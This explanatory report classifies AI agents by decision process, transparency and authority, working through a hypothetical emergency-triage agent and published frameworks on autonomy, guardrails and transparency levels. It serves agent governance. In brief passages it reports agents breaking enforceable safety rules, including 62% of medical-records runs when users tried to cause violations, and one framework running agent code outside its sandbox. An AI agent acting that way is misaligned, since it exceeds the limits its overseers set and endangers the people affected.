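# Classifying AI agents by decision process and transparency, and setting requirements for agents used as tools

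## What an AI agent is, and what it means to use one as a tool

An AI agent is software that takes in information, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out, often over many steps. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, use the example of planning a trip to explain how an agent differs from an ordinary text-generating program. The text generator can propose an itinerary, but an agent can also make the bookings and check that they do not clash with the traveller's other plans.

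Anyone who chooses, specifies, approves or audits an agent needs to know its decision process and its transparency. The decision process is the procedure the agent uses to get from its inputs to a choice. Transparency is how far a given person can find out what the agent did, why it did it and how reliable it is. If the agent advises someone on serious matters, the organisation that uses it also has to settle who decides what.

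In a hypothetical hospital emergency department, an agent reads the records of arriving patients and recommends which patients staff should see first. A triage nurse, whose job is to rank patients by urgency, makes the decision.

### Seven capacities, each a matter of degree

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, describes agency through seven capacities. A system can have more or less of each, so the description gives a profile of the system rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is an agent.

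| Capacity | What it means | In the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the options open to it | It holds each patient's complaint, pulse, blood pressure and waiting time, and the possible places in the queue |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and directing resources towards them | Its makers gave it the goal of getting urgent patients seen early |
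| Expectation | Estimating how well each option would serve the goal | It estimates how much harm a wait would do to each patient |
| Decision-making | Selecting an option and starting on it | It puts patients above a certain risk on a "see first" list |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out a sequence of actions over time | It fetches old notes and laboratory results before it ranks anyone |
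| Learning | Noticing when results differ from expectations, and adjusting | None in service: its makers fixed its behaviour when training ended |
| Autonomy | Using the other six capacities without outside control | It reads and ranks without a prompt from staff |

Chai and Railton use "autonomy" for something the software is able to do. For approval, an agent's autonomy level is instead how far people permit it to proceed without a person's decision. The triage agent can read and rank all night without being prompted and still have no permission to move a patient up the queue.

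Chai and Railton apply the term "agent" broadly. They include a sponge larva, which cannot plan but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to anchor, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. They see little agency in a motion-sensitive light switch, which has one fixed response to one stimulus. Systems that only make predictions usually do not qualify as agents. Their example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures, because it takes no action beyond the prediction.

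A system that only gives advice can still be an agent, although its advice may look much like prediction. Chai and Railton write that some agents act on the world only by communicating with a human who can act. They describe smart glasses that guide the wearer through a task, observe the result and adapt the next instruction. The triage agent works in a similar way, since it looks up the information it needs, revises its ranking as results arrive and affects the patient only through the nurse. A program that received a row of numbers and returned a risk score would be more like AlphaFold, although a wrong score could do the patient the same harm.

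An agent that acts only through people can still have a lot of influence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call an agent's environment "mediated" when the agent affects the outside world only through a human. On their rough scale of likely impact, from 0 to 5, an agent with comprehensive influence through human intermediaries gets a 4, the same as an agent that directly makes substantial changes to the physical world.

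### Why there is no agreed definition

The word "agent" has lacked a settled meaning in AI for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in the field to a 1973 paper on the "actor model", which described programs as active units playing parts in a script. Specialists in robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then adapted the term to their own systems. By 1995 the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings were calling "what is an agent?" an embarrassing question for their field, in a passage that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reprints.

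Language models led to new definitions of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own process and keep control over how it does the task. A fixed script that files expense claims unaided would arguably meet OpenAI's definition and fail Anthropic's. Governments have not settled the definition either. Raji and Bashir quote Singapore's framework of January 2026: "There is no consensus on what defines an agent".

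Sources on agentic AI share some common ground. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, compares 18 of them. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, but only 4 mention data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper. The OECD also separates two terms that marketing material tends to mix up, using "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" mostly for several coordinated agents that divide a task.

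Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people want the definition for different purposes. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: the system must measurably and lastingly change its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of state between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. Researchers who compare agents on a benchmark need such a threshold, or they end up comparing unlike things. But if a hospital's safety rules covered only "agents" in Bent's sense, a supplier could argue that the rules don't apply to a program that merely makes recommendations, because it changes nothing in its environment.

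Chai and Railton's broad reading is therefore safer for choosing and approving systems. It includes the vacuum cleaner, but the harm a mistake could do clearly distinguishes a vacuum cleaner from a triage agent. Statutes have their own definitions, which are binding regardless of what researchers prefer.

The vagueness also affects the people who use agents. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it might do in response.

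### Two meanings of "tool"

The word "tool" is also ambiguous. Engineers use it for a function an agent can call, such as a web search or a database query, and Lassiter and Bent follow this usage when they review measures of "tool use". "Function call" is a clearer name for this kind of use, in which the agent sends a request to another program and gets a result back. In ordinary speech, a tool is something a person uses, so the agent itself can be a tool. Both senses apply to the triage agent, because it makes function calls to the records system and the nurse uses it to help order the queue.

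Buyers should know that "advanced tool use" in a brochure means the agent can access more systems and may be able to change things in them. That may make it a worse tool for the nurse.

A tool-like agent informs, recommends or prepares, while a named person makes the decision and can refuse its output. Three conditions have to hold:

1. A named person makes the decision.
2. That person can judge the agent's output on its merits.
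3. Nothing consequential happens without that person's decision.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should build AI only as a tool, and several published scales grade how far an agent may go beyond that role.

The person officially responsible for a decision may not be the one who makes it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management roles or under automated scheduling. They asked who had authority, meaning who issued the consequential decision, and who had accountability, meaning who had to justify it or live with the consequences. In healthcare, workers kept both. "We make the final call," said one radiologist. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the outcome to customers. In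 the management cases, some systems formally only made recommendations, but everyone expected the worker to follow them. With only 16 interviews and one pattern from each field, the study cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a system can still be called an adviser when in practice it makes the decision.

To judge an output on its merits, a person needs time, skill and some evidence besides the output itself, but does not always need to see how the software works. The nurse can look at the patient, take a pulse and assess whether "see first" makes sense. A prediction about something years away cannot be checked this way, so the person has only the agent's stated reasons and track record to go on. An agent that supplies neither cannot serve as a tool for that task, even if it phrases its output as a suggestion.

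The triage agent may read a record on its own, because reading changes nothing for the patient, though privacy rules may still restrict it. Reordering the queue or cancelling a blood test is a consequential action, so a person has to decide on it first. An agent that goes ahead unless someone stops it within a minute fails this condition, since a nurse who is busy with another patient has not decided anything.

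All this matters most in high-stakes tasks, such as emergency triage, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, rights or livelihood. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) names medical and military decisions as examples, and its survey also covered bail. The stakes depend on the task, not the software, since the same language model may summarise restaurant reviews and the records of patients with chest pain.

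### Process, transparency and authority

Three questions about an AI agent need separate answers: how it decides, how much of its decision process anyone can see, and what it may do without asking. People often treat them as one question.

An approver who considered only transparency would delay a neural network that marks suspicious areas on chest scans, but approve a one-line rule in a benefits office's payment system that stops payments to any claimant who misses two appointments. Nobody, including the network's makers, can say exactly why it marked a given spot, but it only marks the scan, and a radiologist reads the same scan and can ignore the mark. Anyone can understand the payment rule in a few seconds, but it acts alone. If a claimant misses two appointments because of a hospital stay, the rent money stops without any official having looked at the file.

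The benefits rule also shows that a decision process can be simple without being transparent to everyone. If the office keeps the rule secret, its programmers can still state it, but the claimant cannot find out why the money stopped.

The same software can be given different amounts of authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that gives treatment directly through connected devices, and both could use the same model. A description of how an agent reasons also doesn't show how much authority it has. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 people about three kinds of AI, which differed in whether they could report their reasoning accurately and in how human that reasoning was. They introduced each as an AI that "gives you a recommendation or makes a decision". That wording is fine for a survey about reasoning, but a hospital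 buying an AI has to know whether it will recommend or decide.

### The triage case in numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, the emergency department handles 1,000 patients a week, of whom 100 need urgent care. The agent misses 10 of these and wrongly flags 90 others.

| Patients per week | Agent says "see first" | Agent does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need urgent care | 90 | 10 | 100 |
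| Do not need urgent care | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The agent is right about 900 patients in 1,000, or 90%. A supplier might well advertise that figure, but a program that never flagged anyone would be just as accurate and would miss all 100 urgent patients. The separate error counts are more informative. The agent finds 90 of the 100 urgent patients, and half of its 180 flags are false alarms.

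False alarms are much easier for the nurse to find than missed patients. Half of the 180 flagged patients are false alarms, so a nurse who checks the list will soon come across some. The 10 missed patients are among the 820 the agent did not flag, or one in 82. If the nurse looks closely only at flagged patients, the agent has in effect decided that the other 820 can wait, without taking any action. The agent remains a tool only if the nurse still makes a decision about every patient, flagged or not. That takes time, and saving time was presumably one reason for buying the agent.

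A hospital that wants to approve the agent can start by classifying it by its decision process, which limits what anyone could learn about its reasons. The hospital then rates the agent's transparency for the people who need it, here the nurse and whoever audits the department. Next, it assigns the agent's authority and writes requirements that keep the agent within it. Before the agent goes into service, the hospital tests the nurse and agent together on cases where the right answer is known. Afterwards it monitors them, since both the patients and the software will change. If the test result is poor, the hospital reconsiders the agent's authority or goes back to the supplier.

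## How to classify an agent by the way it decides

### The textbook classes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, sort agents into five classes. The most basic is the simple reflex agent, which applies "if this, then that" rules to what it currently senses. A thermostat works this way. A reflex version of the triage agent might flag every patient whose blood oxygen is below 92%. It would keep no record of earlier readings, so it would work well only if the current reading were enough to decide on.

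A model-based agent keeps an internal picture of what it cannot currently sense. It could detect that a patient's pulse had climbed from 70 to 95 in an hour, although a pulse of 95 alone would not trigger any rule. A goal-based agent also has a description of the result its makers want, such as every urgent patient being seen within ten minutes, and searches for a series of actions that would achieve it.

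A utility-based agent scores how good or bad each outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the best total. This helps when every option has drawbacks, where a goal that is only either met or missed is little help. For example, if one doctor is free and two patients are waiting, the agent can compare the harm each might suffer by waiting longer. Ana has a 10% chance of a harm that the agent's makers rated at 20 points, and Ben has a 40% chance of a harm they rated at 4 points. The expected harm is 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 points for Ana and 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 points for Ben, so the agent recommends seeing Ana first, even though Ben is four times as likely to come to harm. A doctor who disagrees can dispute the points, because the makers wrote them down.

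The last class is the learning agent, which has one component that chooses actions and another that adjusts those choices after feedback. An agent of any other class can also learn, so it is easier to ask separately whether the agent will keep changing after the hospital has approved it.

Researchers also divide agents more coarsely into reactive, deliberative and hybrid designs, which Lassiter and Bent describe using 1995 work by Wooldridge and Jennings. Reactive agents answer each stimulus with a ready-made rule and have no internal model of the world. They are fast, but they can cope only with situations their designers anticipated. Deliberative agents reason over a symbolic description of the world. Their designers have to turn the world into symbols accurately, and quickly enough to be useful, which is hard for something like a crowded waiting room. A hybrid triage agent would combine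 an immediate alarm for low oxygen with a slower planner for the rest of the queue.

These classes still help a designer choose what to build. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches reactive, deliberative, hybrid and learning agents to the tasks in a US government framework for cybersecurity. Reactive agents suit rapid responses to events but lack the foresight to hunt for hidden threats. Deliberative and learning agents can plan and adapt, but they need more computing power and upkeep. Malatji did not test these matches in working security systems, so they are only a reasoned starting point.

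### Where language-model agents do not fit

A language-model agent could fit almost any of the textbook classes. It can answer instantly when someone asks whether a blood oxygen of 85% is urgent, and it can also write a plan and follow it. Its notes from earlier steps serve as a picture of the world. But an inspector would not find a separate list of rules, world model or table of scores to read. The agent's goal is a sentence in its instructions, and nobody has written down how the model weighs one harm against another.

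*INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, has a scale called "underspecification", which measures how far a system does its job without being told explicitly how. At level 0, programmers have encoded everything as rules. At level 3, the system has learned most of what it needs from labelled data or from closely supervised trial and error. At level 5, its developers have mostly given it high-level objectives. The textbook classes are based on the assumption that a designer built the model, the goal or the utility as a separate part, which becomes less true as the level rises.

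Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic proposed a more useful distinction in December 2024. As Willison reports in *Building effective agents*, they call a system a "workflow" if its language models follow a pattern that people set in advance, and an "agent" if the models direct their own process. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps this distinction. Both kinds are agents under Chai and Railton's broader definition, but the difference matters a lot for testing.

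*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates two systems only when the difference between them affects a public value, such as accountability or the chance to contest a decision. It therefore puts a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) and a deep neural network in the same black-box class, because even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what either has learned.

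### A working classification

Someone who has to approve an agent can combine these ideas by asking what produces its recommendation and what picks its next step. The answers sort agents into five classes: fixed rules, search or planning over an explicit model, a trained predictor, a fixed workflow with language-model steps, and a language model that chooses its own next step.

With fixed rules, the triage agent checks each patient's age, complaint and vital signs against conditions that programmers wrote, such as "if a patient over 50 has chest pain, see them first". Before use, a doctor can read every rule, and testers can try values on either side of every limit. Anyone can trace a recommendation to the rule behind it. The typical failure is a rule that someone coded wrongly or never wrote. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the software that decides who qualifies for public benefits in Florida,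 Texas and California, where failures typically came from miscoded rules or code that distorted policy. A correctly coded rule can also do harm when applied to real data. In their example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women who took maternity leave.

A planning agent holds an explicit model of the department that covers who is waiting, how many doctors and beds are free, and how fast each condition tends to worsen. It tries different orders for the queue, calculates the expected harm of each and recommends the best one it finds. There are 40,320 ways to order eight patients and more than 479 million ways to order twelve, so in a busy department the program has to take shortcuts and may miss the best order. Testers can check the model's estimates, the points assigned to each harm, and whether the program finds the right answer in small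 cases that they can solve in full. The agent typically fails when its model no longer matches the department. If the model counts three doctors and one has just gone into surgery, the agent's plan will rely on a doctor who isn't available.

A trained predictor learned its rule from past cases. The triage agent would turn the patient's record into numbers, calculate the probability that the patient needs urgent care and flag the patient if that probability is above a cut-off. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Experts can read the weights, as auditors can with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. A deep neural network has too many weights for anyone to read, so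 testers have to study its behaviour. With either method, testers can measure errors on patients who were not in the training data, separately for groups such as women or people over 80.

Predictors typically fail by repeating faults in their training records. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that had learned from ten years of CVs to mark down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or sports. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that no auditor could have traced the bias to a single rule. A triage predictor could similarly learn to underrate the kinds of patients whom past staff had underrated.

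In a fixed workflow, ordinary code runs the same steps for every patient, and a language model does some of them. The code fetches the nurse's note, and the model lists the symptoms in it. The code adds the vital signs, the model rates the urgency from 1 to 5, and the code flags every patient rated 1 or 2. Testers can read the sequence and test each step on its own, for example by comparing the model's symptom lists with doctors' lists for the same 500 notes. The typical failure is an early mistake that later steps pass on. If the model turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain", the urgency rating may be wrong even though the rating step worked correctly.

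Good general test scores from the model's maker cannot replace these local tests. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners with regulations but had not tested it enough on that subject. The chatbot wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

When a language model chooses its own next step, developers give it an instruction, such as "rank the waiting patients", and a set of functions it can call. After each result, the model chooses another call or stops. It might fetch old notes for one patient and blood results for another, and make different calls the next day. Testers can check which functions it can call and how good its recommendations are over many complete runs. They cannot test every sequence of calls, because with five functions and ten calls there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, possibilities. The typical failure is a bad choice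 of step, such as ranking a patient without opening the blood result that would have changed the ranking. The finished list may not show this mistake, so testers also need the record of calls.

### Finding the class from evidence

A supplier's label is weak evidence of an agent's class. Developers have used "chatbot" for both hand-coded conversation trees and systems built on general-purpose models. Estonia's government assistant, Bürokratt, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are now adding a language model that coordinates queries to public databases, so its class is changing under the same name. Researchers are often vague too. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 50 (55%) gave too little detail to classify the system they studied.

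Porter and colleagues warn that a low "autonomy level" can make a system seem safer than it is, and that a name like "Autopilot" can make drivers trust a car too much.

The best evidence of how an agent decides is its orchestration code, which controls the sequence of steps. If the code lists the steps in a fixed order, the agent is a workflow. If the code is a loop that runs whatever function the model names and returns the result to the model, the model is choosing its own steps.

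In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score this code without running the agent, which is cheaper than live testing and cannot cause an accident. They tried it by rating five attributes of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for language-model agents.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
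| Actions | Conversation only | Specific functions that developers set up | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of interactions | Flexible order, limited number | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
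| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters look for particular settings in the code, such as the one that controls when an agent asks for human input. Three researchers scored ten applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own functions outside the framework. Eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code, and seven had the setting under which agents never consult the user. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, but one application, Composio, consistently ran agents' code outside the protective container. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier which defaults it changed.

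The method measures autonomy, so only the orchestration row is directly relevant to the class. A rater still has to look beyond that row, because agents that take turns in a fixed order may each choose their own function calls. Settings can also give a false impression of human control. Under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent asks for input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developers gave it an automatic reply. A system can also consult the user through one agent while several others work without any human input. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection misses behaviour that appears only in use.

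If the supplier will not show its code, the hospital can ask which component picks the next action in a specific case, such as when a blood result has just come back. The answer may be a line of code, the language model's output, or something in between, such as a "router", where the model picks one of several branches that people laid out. If testers can run every branch, they can treat a router as a workflow.

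The hospital can then check the answer by running the same inputs more than once. It should use a frozen copy of the patients' records, so that waiting times don't change between runs, and save the function calls along with the recommendations. Fixed rules and most trained predictors will give the same output every time. A workflow will normally make the same calls, although the model's wording or ratings may vary. If the calls themselves vary, a language model is probably choosing the steps.

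Matching outputs prove less, because a supplier can store old answers or set a language model always to take its most probable next word, and either makes the system look more rule-bound than it is. A short test can also miss rare variation. If an agent takes a different route in 5% of runs, the chance that ten runs all follow the usual route is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A hospital that still can't tell which kind of agent it has should run the tests for a language model that chooses its own steps, since those tests require the fewest assumptions about how the system works.

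### Mixed designs

Some designs combine classes to make a language model easier to check. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) puts the model inside an Agentic Classification Tree, a fixed decision tree of yes/no questions, such as whether the patient is coughing up blood. The model answers each question from the patient's own description, and each answer determines the next question until the tree reaches a verdict. This is a workflow, despite the word "agentic", because the model does not choose its own steps.

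The program works out the questions from labelled examples. It starts with a neutral question, splits the examples by the model's answers and calculates each group's Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the group is. Gini impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. For example, suppose half of 100 descriptions come from tuberculosis patients. Their impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a question puts 36 tuberculosis patients and 4 others in the "yes" group, and 14 tuberculosis patients and 46 others in the "no" group, the impurities are 0.18 and about 0.36. The average, weighted by group size, is about 0.29, much lower than the original 0.5. A language model then compares the examples that the question sorted correctly with those it got wrong, and rewrites the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the version with the lowest impurity and repeats the process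 within each group.

The best version of the tree averaged 72.8% accuracy across four small language models on descriptions of patients with and without tuberculosis. The same models averaged 62.3% when they reasoned freely to an answer. Two older methods that use only the weighted frequency of words scored higher than both averages, with 78.8% for a conventional decision tree and 80.2% for a set of learned if-then rules. The new tree beat these older methods with only one of the four models, reaching 82.3%.

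Grari and colleagues reply that word-based rules are hard to read (one condition is "nasal ≤ 0.238") and handle negation badly, which is a weakness when a note includes "no chest pain". A hospital should still ask a supplier to show that its language model beats a simple method on the hospital's own records.

The tree is easy to inspect. It used five symptoms that medical sources list for tuberculosis but left out four others, including chest pain and loss of appetite, and a doctor could spot these omissions before the program assessed any patients. But the doctor cannot see why the model answered "yes" to a question. Grari and colleagues accept that the model may still hallucinate, and one wrong answer can send a patient down the wrong branch.

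With symbolic guardrails, the language model chooses the steps, and ordinary code blocks any step that breaks a rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that asks to cancel a ticket. The code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer before the cancellation goes through. Other guardrails make the agent verify the customer's identity before it does anything else, or get the customer's confirmation through a fixed procedure that the model can't skip.

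A guardrail needs a rule precise enough for a program to check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found no such rules in 85% of them. They then analysed three sets of rules, for airline customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The team also ran agents with and without these checks.

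| Test | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, users trying to cause violations, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

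Guardrails reduced violations of these rules to zero because the code rejects every call that breaks one. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. The gains in airline service could be due to chance, but those in the other two tests are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message with the reason and can try a safer way. Models newer than GPT-5 may well break fewer rules without guardrails, but only a check in code can rule out violations.

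The zero covers only requirements that code can enforce, which excludes those about tone or common sense and a ban on invented facts. Medicine had the lowest share of enforceable requirements, at 34 of 57. The team built checks for 23 of the 34. One check already existed, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Language models wrote the medical requirements, so a hospital's own list might give a different share.

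In the emergency department, a guardrail could stop the agent from ranking a patient before it has fetched the blood results, or from reordering the queue without the nurse's confirmation. But the guardrail could not make the agent weigh those results correctly, so the hospital would still have to test the quality of the rankings over many complete runs.

### The objection that categories break down

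In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that fixed categories are no longer enough for governing AI, because risk depends on how people use a system and because systems change. A low-risk program can gradually become riskier as its training data change, without triggering a new review. Doctors may also come to trust an advisory system so much that they rarely override it. Engin and Hand would instead track each system along three scales: who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs, and who answers for the results.

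Porter and colleagues also prefer a profile, with eight scales, because a single level hides too much. For example, a car rated "level 3" in one industry's scheme relies on a human to take over, but a ship rated "level 3" in another's does not.

The class of a decision process can help an approver choose what to check, but there are good reasons not to use it as a risk rating. A benefits rule that cuts off a claimant's rent money belongs to the easiest class to check, yet it can still leave someone homeless. A workflow that summarises restaurant reviews and one that summarises patient records both need step-by-step testing, but the one for patient records needs many more test cases and a much lower error rate. If a system spans several classes, the approver can classify and test each component, then identify which one picks the system's next action.

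Engin and Hand also want to keep categories, but they want people to build them on continuous scales and move the boundaries when circumstances change. They compare this with body mass index, where cut-offs at 25 and 30 define "overweight" and "obese". Some boundaries between decision processes are also matters of judgement, such as how many branches a router can have before testers should stop treating it as a workflow.

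An agent's decision process can change when its supplier updates the software. Suppose an update to a triage workflow lets the language model choose which records to fetch. The nurse sees the same list in the same format, but the hospital's step-by-step tests no longer cover what the agent does. The hospital should therefore record the agent's class together with the software version, and classify the agent again whenever the supplier changes the model or the orchestration code.

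## How to rate the transparency of an agent's decisions

An agent's class limits what anyone could learn about its decisions. Within that limit, how much the nurse or an auditor learns depends on what the supplier records, tests and discloses.

### Four parts, and who needs them

An approver can rate four parts separately: what the agent did, why it did it, how sure and how reliable it is, and how its makers built it. Reliability needs its own rating because an agent can accurately describe the rule it followed even when the rule is bad. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes transparency as knowing how an agent works, what it is doing and why, which leaves out reliability.

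An agent's confidence is also different from its reliability. Suppose the agent gives each of 200 patients a 20% chance of getting worse within an hour. If about 40 get worse, the nurse can trust its percentages as stated. If 70 do, the nurse should read "20%" as 35%. The nurse can know this only if someone has compared the agent's past predictions with what happened.

The triage nurse mostly needs the reason for a recommendation and the agent's confidence in it, within a few seconds. An auditor has more time and needs error rates, test methods and a description of how the makers built the agent. If a patient collapses in the waiting room, an investigator needs an exact record of that night. A patient who waited four hours needs the reason in ordinary words and enough detail to spot a factual error in the record.

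Software can log everything an agent does, but a complete log can still be hard to use. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that works overnight, processes more than 120 papers, runs 46 experiments and produces 166 reports. The agent narrows six model families to two and adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Both choices affect the findings, but they are buried in hours of transcript. All 12 researchers interviewed for the paper had trouble working out what their agents had decided and why.

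The team then had 14 researchers review two long runs. The researchers had the complete transcript for both runs, but for one they also had a tree diagram of the directions the agent had pursued and ruled out, and several ways to view its outputs. They rated the agent's decisions as clearer with these additions, and reviewing as much less demanding. These are self-reports from a small group about a system the team itself built. Still, a hospital could reasonably ask its supplier for a short list of the agent's choices as well as the full log. The list might include, for example, the agent's decision to leave two patients out of the ranking because nobody had recorded their pulse.

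### Three published scales

The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 7001-2021 to make transparency measurable. According to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five levels for each of five groups: users, the public, people who certify systems, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal cases. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft. Information counts as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. Each level is a requirement that an assessor can mark as present or absent. In shortened form, these are the draft's levels for robots:

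| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
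| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels build on each other, but the users' levels don't, so a designer may provide the simulation without the manual. Scores for different groups are also independent, so a system can score 4 for investigators and 0 for users.

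A buyer should be wary of the claim that a system "complies with IEEE 7001". Under the draft standard, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, and a robot could do that with only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues call the claim misleading on its own and want suppliers to list the level for every group, with evidence.

Buyers can also use the levels to write a specification. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company requires level 3 for investigators, but not level 4 or 5, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A triage agent has a much wider range of possible reasons for its decisions, so the same argument would support requiring level 4, with a log that includes reasons. The hospital would have to protect that log, because it would contain patients' medical details.

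The scale fits patients less well. They don't operate the triage agent, so they would probably count as members of the public. Winfield and colleagues' levels for the public cover whether a machine identifies itself and what data it collects, neither of which would help a patient find out why others were seen first.

In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now fluently answer the kind of question each level requires, so an agent may appear to reach level 4 with little effort. But under the draft's definition, its answers count only if they are honest, and establishing that takes testing.

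*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a design framework from researchers at Meta, divides transparency into three tiers. At the "algorithmic" tier, the agent can show how information flows through it, including its code and standing instructions. At the "verbalized" tier, it can explain the reasons for its actions in words or code that a user understands. At the "mechanistic" tier, it can expose its internal processing, for example which parts of a neural network contributed to an output.

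An agent has to meet the lower tiers to qualify for a higher one, so a commercial agent that explains its decisions well but whose code is secret doesn't reach even the first tier. Higher tiers are more technically difficult and go deeper, but they are not necessarily more useful to a particular person. For example, a chart of neurons wouldn't help a nurse with a full waiting room.

The third scale starts from what a person needs to know to supervise an agent. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, bases the scale on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its projections, with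 the chance of success and any uncertainty.

At level 1, the nurse's screen might show "See bed 4 first". At level 2, it might show "Oxygen fell from 96% to 91% in 40 minutes, and only one doctor is free". At level 3, it might show "20% chance of needing intensive care if seen after an hour; blood result still missing".

In Chen and colleagues' model, a display can show some levels without the others. In an emergency, for example, a person may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome, which are levels 1 and 3. More information gives the person more to read. Chen and colleagues don't expect a transparent display always to increase trust, because a person who can see that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) describes a later "Dynamic" version of the model, which covers information passing in both directions between person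 and agent.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* gives an example of displays built from this model. Participants chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, with advice from a program. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the program gave each capability, such as fuel consumption. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each capability, and how it had calculated this from conditions in the environment. In a third condition, participants could pick either display for each decision. Such displays do not necessarily help people make better decisions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, found that some improved situation awareness and others had no effect.

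Each scale covers some of the four parts better than others.

| Part | IEEE 7001 (draft) | ADEPTS | Situation-awareness model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Investigators, levels 1 to 3 | Not covered separately | Level 1 |
| Why it did it | Users, level 3; investigators, level 4 | Tiers 2 and 3 | Level 2 |
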